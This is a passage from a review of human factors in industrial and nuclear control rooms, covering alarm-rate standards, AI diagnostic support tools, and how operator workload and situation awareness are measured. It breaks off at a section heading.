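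Suppression removes alarms that are true but expected. If an operator stops a pump, the low-flow alarm downstream adds no information, and the system can hold it back for as long as the pump is off. This works only if the system detects the pump's state correctly. Logic that relied on a false reading, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, could hide the only alarm that contradicted the reading.

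The rate limits came next. The most widely used are in publication 191 of EEMUA, a British association of companies that use engineering equipment. They apply to each operator:

| Alarms reaching one operator | EEMUA's description |
|---|---|
| Long-term average above 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Long-term average of 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Long-term average of 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
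| Long-term average below 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| More than 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Definitely excessive |
| 20 to 100 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Hard to cope with |
| Fewer than 10 in the 10 minutes after a major upset | Should be manageable |

The American standard, ISA-18.2, gives similar figures: about one alarm per ten minutes (roughly 150 a day) is very likely acceptable, and about two per ten minutes (300 a day) is the most an operator can manage. It treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. The international standard, IEC 62682, builds on ISA-18.2 and uses the same figures. Milford Haven's final rate, about 257 per ten minutes, was more than 25 times the flood threshold, or about 13 times if the two operators split the alarms evenly.

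These three documents do not independently confirm one another. EEMUA's guidance grew out of an HSE-funded survey of British chemical and power plants, which was still under way when Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) described it in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*. Industry took a close interest. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a 1997 colloquium on alarms records that the organisers had to turn away more than 30 people, and that BP was among the contributors to the planned guidelines. Once the survey results were in, Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) warned in *Alarming performance* that poor alarm systems can make operators miss critical events, which had contributed to several major accidents.

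The limits therefore rest on what operators reported, how real alarm systems behaved and what experienced engineers thought reasonable, not on an experiment that gradually raised the alarm rate until operators began to miss things. This is decent evidence that 100 alarms in ten minutes is too many, but weak evidence for setting the limit at ten rather than seven or fifteen.

Arithmetic also supports the order of magnitude, since ten alarms in ten minutes leave the operator one minute to notice each alarm, check a trend and act. A minute is plenty for an alarm that confirms what the operator expects, but far too little for one that requires sending someone into the plant. EEMUA allows for this by adding that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult if several need a complex response.

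A daily alarm count can reveal little on its own. At an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998, operators had 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group. That is only just above the level later defined as manageable in ISA-18.2. During one incident, the same plant produced 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, or nearly twelve hours of continuous alarms. Operators who have learned on ordinary days that most alarms need no action are poorly placed to notice the important one during a flood of alarms.

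### Woods on attention

Woods treats alarms as a way of directing attention. An operator who hears an alarm while tracing a fault has to decide whether to interrupt that work. To decide well, the operator needs to know roughly what the alarm is about before turning to it, much as someone in a meeting can tell from a few overheard words whether a nearby conversation matters. A buzzer with an equipment code provides almost none of this information, so the operator must either break off for every alarm or ignore them all.

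A serious fault disturbs many parts of the plant at once, so alarms come fastest when the operator is busiest and most needs help deciding where to look. An alarm's meaning also depends on context. For example, low flow is routine after a planned stop but urgent otherwise. Woods therefore doubted that reducing the number of alarms could solve the problem by itself, since an alarm that is useless in one situation may be the best clue in another.

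He also explored the effects of seeing a large plant through a few screens, which the NRC describes as a keyhole view. To see information on another display, an operator must know the display exists, remember where it is, go to it, and keep the first set of numbers in mind. Under pressure, operators avoid this effort by staying on a display they know. They may then miss a change that was one click away, with nothing to alert them.

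Woods proposed giving operators an overview that stays visible and designing displays that carry over some context when operators move between them. On this account, a separate window for an AI diagnosis is another display to navigate to. Its usefulness depends on whether it shows operators where to look in the rest of the plant.

### Does an AI tool remove load or add to it?

Bye writes that alarm flooding has been a problem in process industries for decades, and describes two ways to use AI. It could filter the alarms before they reach the operator, or it could advise the operator, who would still analyse the alarms. The second approach leaves every alarm in place and adds the AI's output.

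Bye also notes that operators often read alarms as a pattern. A familiar cluster gives them an overview of the plant's state before they have read a single message. A filter that removes nine of the ten alarms in the cluster reduces the load by shortening the list, but it also removes the pattern. The operator then depends on the filter's choice and can't see the alarms needed to question it.

Cho and Lee's interface, designed at UNIST in South Korea, is an unusually complete attempt to ration what an adviser shows. They divide its information into two groups:

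- Always shown: the plant's state, the alarm that something is abnormal, the top diagnosis, and whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the matching procedure.
- Shown on request: other candidate diagnoses with confidence levels, trends, the reasons for the diagnosis, details of the sensor checks, and the margin before the reactor trips.

The finished screen shows more than this plan requires, with separate panels for the time left before a trip and for a plant diagram of the contributing systems. Always showing the time left seems sensible, since an operator who does not know that it is short has no reason to ask for it. Details of whatever the operator selects open in a shared side panel, so the evidence does not cover the diagnosis.

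Of the three kinds of overload, the design best addresses time and significance. It can flag a deviation before any alarm goes off, which gives the crew more time, and the margin panel lets them judge how urgent the problem is. The entry-condition table and the plant diagram point to readings that matter. However, the design does not reduce the number of signals. Cho and Lee list missing a critical alarm under overload among the errors they want to prevent, but their remedy adds entry conditions and sensor checks to the information shown and leaves the alarm system unchanged.

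Two details of the display could mislead operators. The plant diagram colors systems by how much they contribute to the diagnosis, with red for the most, orange for the middle and yellow for the least. An operator used to red meaning danger could think a red system is in the worst condition, when it only had the most influence on the model. The panel also shows sensor checks only when it finds a fault. This saves space, but an empty panel looks the same whether all the sensors are sound or the check has stopped working. Operators at Three Mile Island read too much into a similar indication.

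Information load also depends on how much the operator must read when in doubt about a diagnosis. Going by the published description, an operator who accepts the diagnosis needs two selections, one to open the tool and one to jump to the procedure. An operator who wants to check it needs seven: opening the tool, listing the candidates, selecting a system, selecting one of its variables to see the trend, selecting an entry condition, selecting its variable, and going to the procedure. Checking also requires reading between selections, and more of both if a second candidate needs checking. Much of the reduction in load therefore comes from not checking the diagnosis.

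An invented example shows what this does to the time. Suppose an operator needs 120 seconds to diagnose a fault without help, 15 seconds to read the tool's answer and 40 seconds to check it. When the tool is right, the diagnosis takes 55 seconds. When it is wrong and the operator catches it, the operator has to start again, and the total is 175 seconds. In general, with U for the unaided time, r for reading, c for checking and p for the share of cases in which the tool is right, the average time is

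T = r + c + (1 − p) × U

and the tool saves time on average when p is greater than (r + c) / U, here 46%. A tool that is right nine times in ten brings the average down to 67 seconds. But if the reactor trips after 150 seconds, the crew working alone has 30 seconds to spare, while the crew with wrong advice is 25 seconds late. The average load falls and the worst case gets worse, so a trial that reports only mean times can miss the cost of wrong advice.

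Cho and Lee say that keeping everything on one screen reduces cognitive load and supports faster, more accurate judgement. They offer no measurements for this, so the reduction in load is still a design goal. They plan to assess usability, situation awareness and decision-making in future trials with operators.

### Interruptions during diagnosis

A diagnostic tool that alerts operators also interrupts them. Researchers measure the disruption partly by the resumption lag, which Zahabi, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Interruption Similarity and Complexity on Assembly Operation Performance*, define as the time a person takes to return to the main task after finishing the interrupting one. They noted that earlier studies disagreed about whether interruptions do more harm when they are complex or when they resemble the main task.

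In *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues studied how interruptions affect fault diagnosis on a simulated nuclear plant. They interrupted participants during diagnosis with a request to look up a parameter, an audio task or an alarm to confirm. Each kind of interruption had a simple and a complex version, and some kinds resembled diagnosis more closely than others.

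After complex interruptions, participants made fewer correct diagnoses, took longer to diagnose and to resume the diagnosis, and had a higher workload. The kind of interruption did not affect correctness or workload, but interruptions that resembled diagnosis lengthened both the diagnosis and the time taken to resume it. People with greater working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, resumed faster, especially after complex interruptions.

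Pan and colleagues suggest minimizing tasks that resemble diagnosis, or limiting their time, while operators are working on a critical fault, but say the findings first need to be confirmed with licensed operators in realistic simulators. The findings also call for care because the interruptions differed in more than their similarity to diagnosis. An audio task uses hearing, while looking up a parameter competes for vision and the screen. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* reports an experiment with 80 graduates entering the profession, in which interruptions using the same sense as the main task reduced awareness more than those using the other sense. Some of the apparent effect of similarity in the diagnosis experiment could therefore come from a conflict between two visual tasks.

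The effect may also shrink when the main task is hard. *The influence of task similarity and primary task complexity on interruption effects* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people watched a stream of items and compared each with one seen a few steps earlier. Interruptions similar to this task were more disruptive than dissimilar ones, markedly so when the comparison was easy and less so as it became harder. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is more like the harder comparisons, although a memory exercise is very different from control-room work.

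An AI tool's message about a possible diagnosis is a difficult case because it is so closely related to what the operator is already doing. The operator has to take in another explanation, weigh its evidence and compare it with the current one. But the interruptions in these experiments were extra tasks, whereas a correct early diagnosis could save far more time than it takes to consider. To separate the disruption from the benefit, an experiment would have to send the same message early and late, with right and wrong advice, and compare each run with one in which the tool shows nothing until the operator asks.

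### Measuring information load

The simplest measure is the number of alarms per operator in each ten-minute period, which any plant or simulator can take from its logs. The average alone is misleading because it can hide a severe alarm flood. A day has 144 such periods, so 144 alarms average one per period whether they are spread evenly or 100 of them arrive in a single period. Evaluators should therefore report the peak and the share of periods with more than ten alarms. They also need to decide in advance whether an alarm that flickers on and off thirty times counts once or thirty times.

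Alarm counts leave out everything else the operator reads. If a tool suppresses 40 alarms and sends 15 messages of its own, each with three candidate diagnoses and a paragraph of reasons, the alarm rate looks excellent, but the operator may have more to read than before. Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting both alarms and tool messages when they compare runs with and without the tool.

Some researchers compute the load from the display itself, with the information entropy used in communication theory:

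H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the display shows state i, and H is in bits. A panel equally likely to show any of eight states carries 3 bits, and an indicator light equally likely to be on or off carries 1. Designers can use H to compare two layouts before building them. It doesn't account for whether the information is relevant or true. The valve light at Three Mile Island carried at most one bit, but its misleading signal did more harm than the hundred alarms.

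Evaluators can measure the work that the keyhole view creates by counting the displays an operator opens during a scenario. The simulator records each move, so they can compare the total with the fewest displays needed. A high count can mean that the operator is lost or is carefully checking the tool's advice. An operator who accepts a false diagnosis without looking at anything else will have the lowest count. The count can be interpreted only alongside a record of whether the diagnosis was correct, and some extra displays are a good sign when it was wrong.

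Measuring how long operators take to find a value tests the layout more directly. During a run, the evaluator asks for a reading, such as the pressure in the nitrogen supply, and records the time taken and whether the answer is right. Pan and colleagues used an almost identical parameter request as an interruption. Asking during the diagnosis slows it, so evaluators should either ask at a natural pause or treat the question as part of the test and ask it at the same points in every run.

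Gaze data, recorded by an eye-tracking camera, show how long operators take to look at a new alarm, how they divide their time between the tool and the plant's own readings, and how often they look back and forth between the two. *Visual attention capture effect in cross-screen interaction of fault alarms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined eye movements with behavioural measures to study how a fault alarm on one screen of a nuclear control system draws attention from another. For a diagnostic support tool, it is useful to measure how long operators look at the supporting evidence before accepting the advice. If that time drops to nearly zero over a few sessions, the tool has reduced the load partly because operators have stopped checking the evidence.

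Eye tracking doesn't show whether operators understand what they look at. At Three Mile Island, an eye tracker could have recorded the operators looking at the valve light without showing that they had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. To learn how an operator interpreted a reading, evaluators have to ask, or infer it from what the operator does next.

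## Mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Unlike information load, it also depends on the person doing the task. An operator who has seen the methanol tank lose its nitrogen a dozen times recognises the pattern with little effort, while a new recruit may need nearly all their capacity to interpret the same readings in the same time. Tiredness also raises workload because it reduces capacity.

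Difficulty, like information load, is a property of the task. *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction in Nuclear Power Plant* describes an experiment in which students with an engineering background worked through simulated emergency procedures, each with a calculated complexity score. The scores accounted for about 79% of the variation in how long the procedures took. They matched the students' own workload ratings less well, since people differ in how hard they find the same procedure.

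Stress is the response to threat or pressure, and it can occur without much mental work. For example, a control-room operator's heart may pound while they wait for a field operator to report whether a cooling valve has opened, even if they have nothing to do.

### Too much and too little

An operator near the limit of their capacity usually works harder at first, which keeps performance up for a while. Trained crews drop less important tasks and share out the rest. Braarud and Pignoni (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators*, looked for signs of this in 21 reports on simulator studies with professional operators at Halden, from 2001 to 2020. In demanding scenarios, operators lost some of their overview of the plant. Some crews stopped at one procedure step for 10 to 15 minutes, presumably because they could not make sense of the plant's response. Others started to discuss doubtful indications,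 got busy with something else and never reached a conclusion.

Braarud and Pignoni also list reduced verification among the ways operators adapt to high workload. This is worrying for a diagnostic support tool, because operators have the least capacity to check its advice in the disturbances where checking is most needed.

Too little work also does harm. *Experienced mental workload, perception of usability, their interaction and impact* notes that people can become frustrated or annoyed when workload is low. Attention drifts during a long uneventful shift, and an operator who has been doing almost nothing has to work out the state of the plant again when something fails. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, points out that people can rate an apparently undemanding monitoring task as extremely high in workload because it is boring. A high rating therefore does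 not always mean that the operator had too much to do.

### NASA-TLX

Most studies measure workload by asking people to rate it. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland (1988) developed from 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines workload as the cost to an operator of achieving a particular level of performance. Hart and Staveland found that some people use the word to mean time pressure, while others mean effort or how badly things went, so a single overall rating does not show which of these was high.

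NASA-TLX therefore has six scales, each from 0 to 100:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and searching the task required.
- Physical demand: how much bodily activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt.
- Performance: how well the person thinks they did, from good (0) to poor (100).
- Effort: how hard they had to work to do that well.
- Frustration: how irritated, insecure or discouraged they felt.

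Performance is easy to misread because a high number means a bad result. An operator who gives it 10 is claiming near-complete success.

The original scoring has a second step. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person chooses the one that is closer to their own idea of workload. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the 15 choices mean that the weights always add up to 15. With r for the ratings and w for the weights, the two ways of scoring are:

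Unweighted = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / 6

Weighted = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose an operator tries two diagnostic tools in matched scenarios and gives these ratings (all invented):

| Scale | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 60 |
| Performance (high = poor) | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Effort | 3 | 65 | 55 |
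| Frustration | 1 | 35 | 55 |
| **Unweighted score** | | **50** | **50** |
| **Weighted score** | | **66** | **58.7** |

For tool A, the six ratings add up to 300, which gives an unweighted score of 50. The weighted sum is 400 + 0 + 280 + 80 + 195 + 35 = 990, and dividing by 15 gives 66. Both scores come from the same ratings, so the 16-point gap is due entirely to the scoring method. Someone comparing an unweighted 50 from one study with a weighted 66 from another could easily conclude that the second tool is more tiring, even if the operators' answers were identical.

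Which tool looks easier also depends on the score used. The two tools tie on the unweighted score, but tool B looks easier by about seven points on the weighted score because it reduces mental demand and temporal demand, to which this operator gives the most weight. Another operator could give the same ratings but choose performance five times, frustration four, mental demand three, temporal demand two and effort once. That operator's weighted scores would be 52.3 for tool A and 58.3 for tool B, so tool A would look easier.

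Neither score is consistently better. Hart found 29 studies that compared them, and the unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and about the same in the rest. In control rooms, the unweighted score has a slight disadvantage. Physical demand is low whatever tool the crew uses, so that rating hardly changes and dilutes any change in the other five. A 10-point fall in mental demand lowers the unweighted score by 1.7 points and the first operator's weighted score by 3.3.

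The safest course is to choose one scoring method before the trial and also publish all six scales. The separate scales in the table are more informative than either total. They show that tool B requires less thinking but leaves the operator less satisfied with the result and more frustrated, which suggests checking how often its advice was wrong or hard to understand.

A seven-point difference may also be noise. If 12 operators try both tools and the differences between each operator's two ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around the average difference is about 9.5 points either way. Half the crews should start with each tool, because a rating can shift with whatever the person did just before. The scenarios also have to be demanding enough for a difference to appear, and the GridOptions tasks were not.

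Ratings also depend on memory. Hart and Staveland note that each moment's experience is replaced by the next, so a questionnaire after a 40-minute scenario captures what the operator remembers and may understate two very demanding minutes in the middle. Asking more often helps but interrupts the task. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* describes a team that stopped using NASA-TLX between blocks of trials because participants had to leave the workbench to fill it in. The team instead asked for spoken ratings from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning no spare capacity.

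Researchers have not agreed on a score above which workload is too high. Hart (2006) thought a useful limit was still a long way off, and Braarud and Pignoni (2023) wrote that ways of finding one were still lacking. A score of 66 therefore does not show that workload is too high, and a drop to 58 does not show that the workload has become safe.

### Is NASA-TLX valid for control-room work?

NASA-TLX comes from aviation, and only about 3% of the 550 studies in Hart's survey concerned power plants. Piloting is also mentally demanding, but diagnosis in a control room can require several people to reason together for long periods with incomplete or false information. A valid score would have to rise as the reasoning gets harder and measure something other than how well the operator thinks the diagnosis went.

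*Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, by Per Øivind Braarud of the Halden project (2021), examined both NASA-TLX and SART, a questionnaire on which people rate their own situation awareness, for cognitively complex work with machines. Two years later, Braarud and Pignoni still described the validity of self-ratings as open to question. They also objected more broadly that the available techniques detect changes in workload but leave the investigator to interpret them.

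Workload scores need particular caution in diagnosis because the performance scale asks operators to judge their own success, and an operator who has confidently accepted a wrong diagnosis will report success. If this mistaken judgement moves the performance rating from 40 to 10, the unweighted score falls by five points and the weighted score in the example by four.

The case for keeping NASA-TLX is based on Hart and Staveland's finding that different people gave the same task very different scores but ranked tasks from easy to hard quite consistently. A study that compares each operator with and without the tool relies on that consistency, but comparing one group's average with another's, or with a figure from the literature, does not.

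### Secondary tasks

In a secondary-task test, the operator does a second task during the main job, and performance on the second task shows how much mental capacity is left. While diagnosing the tank failure, for example, an operator might press a button whenever a small light comes on. If the response takes 0.5 seconds with no other work, 1.1 seconds during an unaided diagnosis and 0.8 seconds with a diagnostic tool, the tool seems to have freed some capacity. The method can detect workload changes that don't appear in main-task performance, since an operator can keep diagnosing correctly by trying harder.

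Responses to the light can be compared only if the operator gives the main task the same priority each time. An operator may ignore the light by choice rather than for lack of capacity, or may neglect the plant because they enjoy responding quickly to the light. The extra task also interrupts the operator, and watching for a light interferes more with a tool that the operator reads than with one that speaks.

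Evaluators can measure workload with a task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging low-priority alarms or keeping the shift log, instead of adding an artificial one. In a study cited in the Halden review, acknowledgement was worse in complex, high-load scenarios than in simpler ones. A late acknowledgement can also be a sensible choice in an alarm flood, so someone who knows the plant still has to judge whether the crew was overloaded or prioritizing correctly.

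### Physiological signals

Sensors record continuously without requiring the operator to answer questions, but all the common signals respond to other things as well as mental effort.

| Signal | Usual change as workload rises | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Pupils widen | Brightness of the screen and room, excitement |
| Heart rate and variability | Rate rises, variation between beats falls | Walking, talking, caffeine, fitness, fear |
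| Skin conductance | Rises as the skin sweats | Heat, fear, being startled by an alarm |
| EEG (electrical activity of the brain) | Slow theta waves get stronger, alpha waves weaker | Blinking, jaw and neck muscles, drowsiness |

Confounds are worst when the tool itself causes them. A diagnosis panel with a white background makes operators' pupils shrink, which looks like a drop in workload compared with the older, darker display. Evaluators would have to match the brightness of the two displays to remove this effect.

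It is hard to separate the effects of fear from those of mental workload. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* summarises a study of 22 nuclear operators in a simulated large-scale accident, in which measures of heart rate and its variability tracked the increase in workload and agreed with NASA-TLX. This is encouraging, especially with real operators, but the researchers used the heart measures as an index of stress. A severe accident raises both stress and mental workload, so the agreement cannot show which one the sensors detected. A fairer test would include a calm but difficult diagnosis and a frightening but simple one.

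Physiological responses also differ between people. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* tested 23 male students instead of licensed operators, and acknowledges that the two groups' nervous systems respond differently. The students were all well rested and free of anything that affects heart rate, so a tired night-shift crew that had been drinking coffee would not have qualified.

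EEG measures brain activity more directly than other workload measures do, and it can work in busy settings. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), on handing control of a car back to its driver, cites a study in which an EEG measure of workload rose with the number of aeroplanes present. It also warns that physiological measures in general can be extremely hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025), on people using data visualisations, compares EEG with self-reports and, as its title indicates, finds that they diverge. When two measures disagree in a trial of a diagnostic tool, evaluators should report both. With no true value to check against, they may be tempted to pick the one that favours the tool.

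### A tool that names the procedure

An early test of workload with a diagnostic tool for nuclear operators comes from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures* (Hsieh 謝, 2010) describes a tool built from interviews, observations and a study of the procedures. The tool collects unusual symptoms, applies rules to them and suggests the abnormal operating procedures that probably fit. Hsieh then compared diagnosis with and without the tool, measuring decision time, errors and NASA-TLX scores.

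Hsieh reports that decision time fell by about 25% and accuracy rose by about 18%. Hsieh also reports fewer wrong solutions and a lower workload, but the thesis abstract gives no figure for either. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) say that the tool also cut errors by 25%. Hsieh gives that figure only for decision time, so the error figure is probably a mistake. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues also measured workload in their own experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant.

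Abbas and colleagues report that their participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, who received training and had to pass a qualification test. That makes the result more relevant than one from untrained volunteers. But novices have the most to gain from a tool that matches symptoms to procedures, since experienced operators already know many of those matches. It is also unclear whether the 18% gain in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. If unaided accuracy were 70%, a gain of 18 percentage points would raise it to 88%, while a relative gain of 18% would raise it to about 83%.

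The lower workload is believable, because searching through the procedures is tedious and a computer does it well. But Hsieh drew the rules from the procedures, so the tool probably suggested the right procedure in most trials. The result therefore shows little about workload when the suggestion is wrong.

### Estimating workload live

Some designers want the tool to adjust to the operator's workload as it changes. It might hide its list of alternative diagnoses when the operator seems overloaded, or hand back some of the work when the operator seems idle. The tool would have to estimate workload every few seconds, and errors in the estimate would affect the plant's displays. If an operator sweats because the room is hot and the tool classifies this as overload, it could remove information the operator was using.

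*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, proposes a system that estimates workload without sensors on the operator. One program maps each written procedure onto the buttons and pages of the control-room screens. A simulated operator, built on the psychological model ACT-R, then works through the same steps and predicts how long they take and how demanding they are. A language model estimates the chance of human error. Finally, a "safety gate" combines these estimates and, when the risk is high, restricts the system to suggestions that a person must approve.

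Xiao and colleagues used a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor plant, where operators run two reactors from one control room, to test a system that predicts operators' workload. For a shutdown, the system predicted a workload of 55.8 for the first reactor operator and 33.3 and 36.7 for the other two. These are unweighted NASA-TLX scores. The team scored the performance scale so that higher ratings meant greater success, and averaging the published ratings with that scale reversed gives exactly these values.

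The evidence from human participants is limited. Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students but later refer to six participants. Six may be the right number, because three people working for at most 40 minutes each could not have produced the roughly three hours of data reported. The simulated operator's predicted times reportedly matched the recorded cursor movements closely. The team also says NASA-TLX questionnaires confirmed its workload estimates, but does not publish the scores. Nobody worked both with and without the system for comparison. The experiment therefore offers some support for the predicted times and hardly any for the claim that the system helps operators.

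A deeper limit of the design is that the simulated operator cannot detect the condition of the person at the desk, such as poor sleep. It can predict that a procedure step with 11 consecutive screen actions is hard, which is useful to a designer, but the spread of times around its prediction comes from general guidance by the US regulator. With the recommended setting, the slowest one in twenty operators takes about 1.6 times as long as the median, whoever is on shift. The error estimate can also take up to 150 seconds, by which time a fast disturbance may have tripped the reactor. When the gate detects overload, it adds to the operator's work by presenting a suggestion to read, an explanation of the risk and a decision to approve.

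Braarud and Pignoni describe a simulator study of professional operators that gives better evidence for live estimation. A classifier predicted the operators' self-reported workload with 72% accuracy from the pitch, loudness and speed of their speech, the number of alarms and how often they used the system. The operators did not have to wear sensors. However, the classifier learned to predict ratings, so it reproduces any flaws in them, and a 28% error rate is high for a system that rearranges a control-room display.

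Work with brain sensors is at a similar stage. *CLAd-VR* (2025) adapts training in drilling metal parts to the trainee's EEG, but it is based on a small pilot dataset, and its developers had not yet run controlled user studies. Xiao and colleagues also plan to add eye tracking, pupil size and EEG, so that their estimate would draw on measurements of the real operator, though it would also be subject to all the confounds in the table of signals.

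### When a lower score is bad news

A fall in reported workload does not by itself show that a diagnostic tool helps, because operators who have stopped checking the tool's advice also report less work. In an invented example, operators score 66 on NASA-TLX when diagnosing alone, 51 when they use the tool and check its answer against the readings, and 23 when they accept its answer without checking. If half of them check and half do not, the average is 37, a fall of 29 points. The fall would be only 15 points if everyone checked, and it grows as more operators stop checking.

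An operator who rechecks every correct diagnosis gains little from the tool, but checking less is reasonable only when the tool is almost always right and its rare mistakes are obvious or harmless. Diagnostic tools do not meet these conditions, because a classifier can give a high score to the wrong fault when the real one is missing from its list, and the operator may have no other warning.

Hart and Staveland's definition also counts against the inference. If workload is the burden of achieving a particular level of performance, two scores are comparable only when the crews performed equally well. A crew that misses the real fault can have a lower workload because it did less of the task. Evaluators therefore need the share of correct diagnoses alongside each workload score, calculated separately for runs with right and wrong advice.

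In wrong-advice scenarios, where the evaluators make the tool give a false diagnosis, low workload scores are a bad sign rather than a good one. An operator who notices that the diagnosis does not fit the readings has to work out why, so workload should go up. If the scores stay as low as they were with good advice, the operators probably did not notice.

The number of readings an operator opens before accepting the tool's advice helps to explain the workload score. Few checks and a low score suggest that the operator relied on the tool's judgement. Few checks and a high score suggest that the operator had no capacity left to check, which calls for a different remedy, such as a shorter list of evidence or help from a colleague.

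How operators use the capacity that a tool frees also matters. During the tank failure, evaluators could introduce a slow drift in a pump elsewhere in the plant and record how long the operator takes to find it. If operators with the tool find the drift sooner and still catch the false diagnoses, the lower workload has had a practical benefit. If they find it no sooner, they may have used the saved effort to watch the tool.

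## Comprehension of the plant's state

An operator can have mental capacity to spare and still not know what the plant is doing. Human-factors researchers call knowledge of the plant's state "situation awareness". Most studies use Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

On the methanol tank, an operator reaches the first level by noticing that the pressure is falling and that no nitrogen is flowing. The second level is understanding that the pump is drawing liquid out with no gas to replace it. The third is expecting the pressure to hit its limit within minutes, and knowing that the backup supply starts too slowly to prevent this unless the pump also slows down. People can fail at any level. At Three Mile Island the operators failed at the second, because they had the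 readings but did not understand what they meant.

### Why a correct diagnosis is not enough

When operators work without a diagnostic tool, diagnosis and awareness of the plant's state usually go together, because they have to look at the plant to find the cause. A tool can separate the two, because an operator can read "loss of nitrogen supply" off its panel and report it correctly without knowing whether the pressure is near its limit. Another operator may know that the tank is losing gas and has about four minutes left, but not yet whether a valve or the whole supply has failed. If Rasmussen was right that operators first need to know which balance is upset, the second operator is better placed to protect the tank.

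An operator who copies the tool's diagnosis without understanding the plant's state has little chance of noticing that the diagnosis is wrong or that the remedy is not working, and will struggle to take over if the tool fails (the out-of-the-loop problem). A trial that scores only the diagnosis misses these problems, because an operator who copies a correct diagnosis receives full marks.

### Questions with the simulator stopped

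Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), compares what operators know with the simulator's record. Evaluators freeze the simulator at a moment the operators cannot predict and blank the screens. The operators then answer questions at each of the three levels. An evaluator might ask whether the nitrogen flow to the methanol tank is normal, low or zero; why the pressure is changing; and whether the pressure will still be above its limit in two minutes. Then the scenario resumes.

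The score is the share of correct answers, usually reported separately for each question. With three options, guessing gets a third of the answers right on average, so a score of 40% is only slightly better than guessing.

The main objection to SAGAT is that blank screens force operators to answer from memory. In a real control room they don't need to remember a value they can find in two seconds. The questions may also change what operators do next, since someone who has just answered one about the backup supply will probably start watching it. Evaluators limit this by drawing questions at random from a longer list and running some scenarios without a freeze for comparison.

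Blanking the screens in a trial of a diagnostic tool usefully hides the tool's panel, but an operator can still remember the words on it. The most revealing questions are therefore about things the panel does not show, such as the pressure trend in a neighbouring unit.

In the 1990s the Halden project adapted this method for nuclear plants as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Operators with thousands of readings seldom need exact values, so SACRI asks how a reading compares with a few minutes ago, with normal operation, or with where it is heading. The scoring separates operators who notice changes from operators who tend to answer "changed" to everything. With H for the share of real changes that the operator reports and F for the share of steady readings that the operator wrongly reports as changed, a common formula is

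A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

for H at least as large as F. An operator who spots eight of ten changes and wrongly reports two of ten steady readings scores 0.875. One who answers "changed" nine times out of ten whatever the reading did would look better on real changes alone, but scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

Halden researchers later developed the Process Overview Measure, which focuses on monitoring. Plant experts choose the readings whose changes matter in a given scenario, and operators report whether each one has risen, fallen or stayed the same in the last few minutes. The measure mostly tests the first level of awareness. It is useful for evaluating an AI tool whose panel may draw operators' eyes away from the rest of the plant, but it provides little evidence of whether they understand the fault.

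### Questions during the run, and self-rating

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulator running and the screens visible. In its standard form, evaluators signal that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the evaluators time the answer. An operator who understands the plant answers at once or goes straight to the right display, while one who has lost track has to search. Operators therefore get credit for knowing where to look, which they do not get under SAGAT.

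Questioning operators in the middle of a diagnosis interrupts them when interruptions do the most harm. AI tools create a further problem, because an operator who is asked "why did the low-pressure alarm go off?" can read out the answer if the tool's panel is visible.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no interruption because operators rate themselves after the scenario. It has ten scales, usually from 1 to 7, in three groups:

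- Demand (D): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply (S): how alert the operator was, how well they concentrated and divided their attention, and how much capacity they had to spare.
- Understanding (U): how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt.

The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

and can run from −14 to 46. Suppose an operator has U = 15, D = 12 and S = 16. The score is 15 − (12 − 16) = 19. Now the operator gets an AI tool that makes the situation feel simpler, so that D drops to 8 while the other two stay the same. The score becomes 15 − (8 − 16) = 23, a gain of four points with no gain in understanding. Even if understanding falls to 12, the score is 20, still higher than without the tool.

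Evaluators can avoid this by reporting U, D and S separately. Operators also don't know what they have missed, which is an unavoidable weakness of both SART and the performance scale of NASA-TLX.

### The CISC experiment

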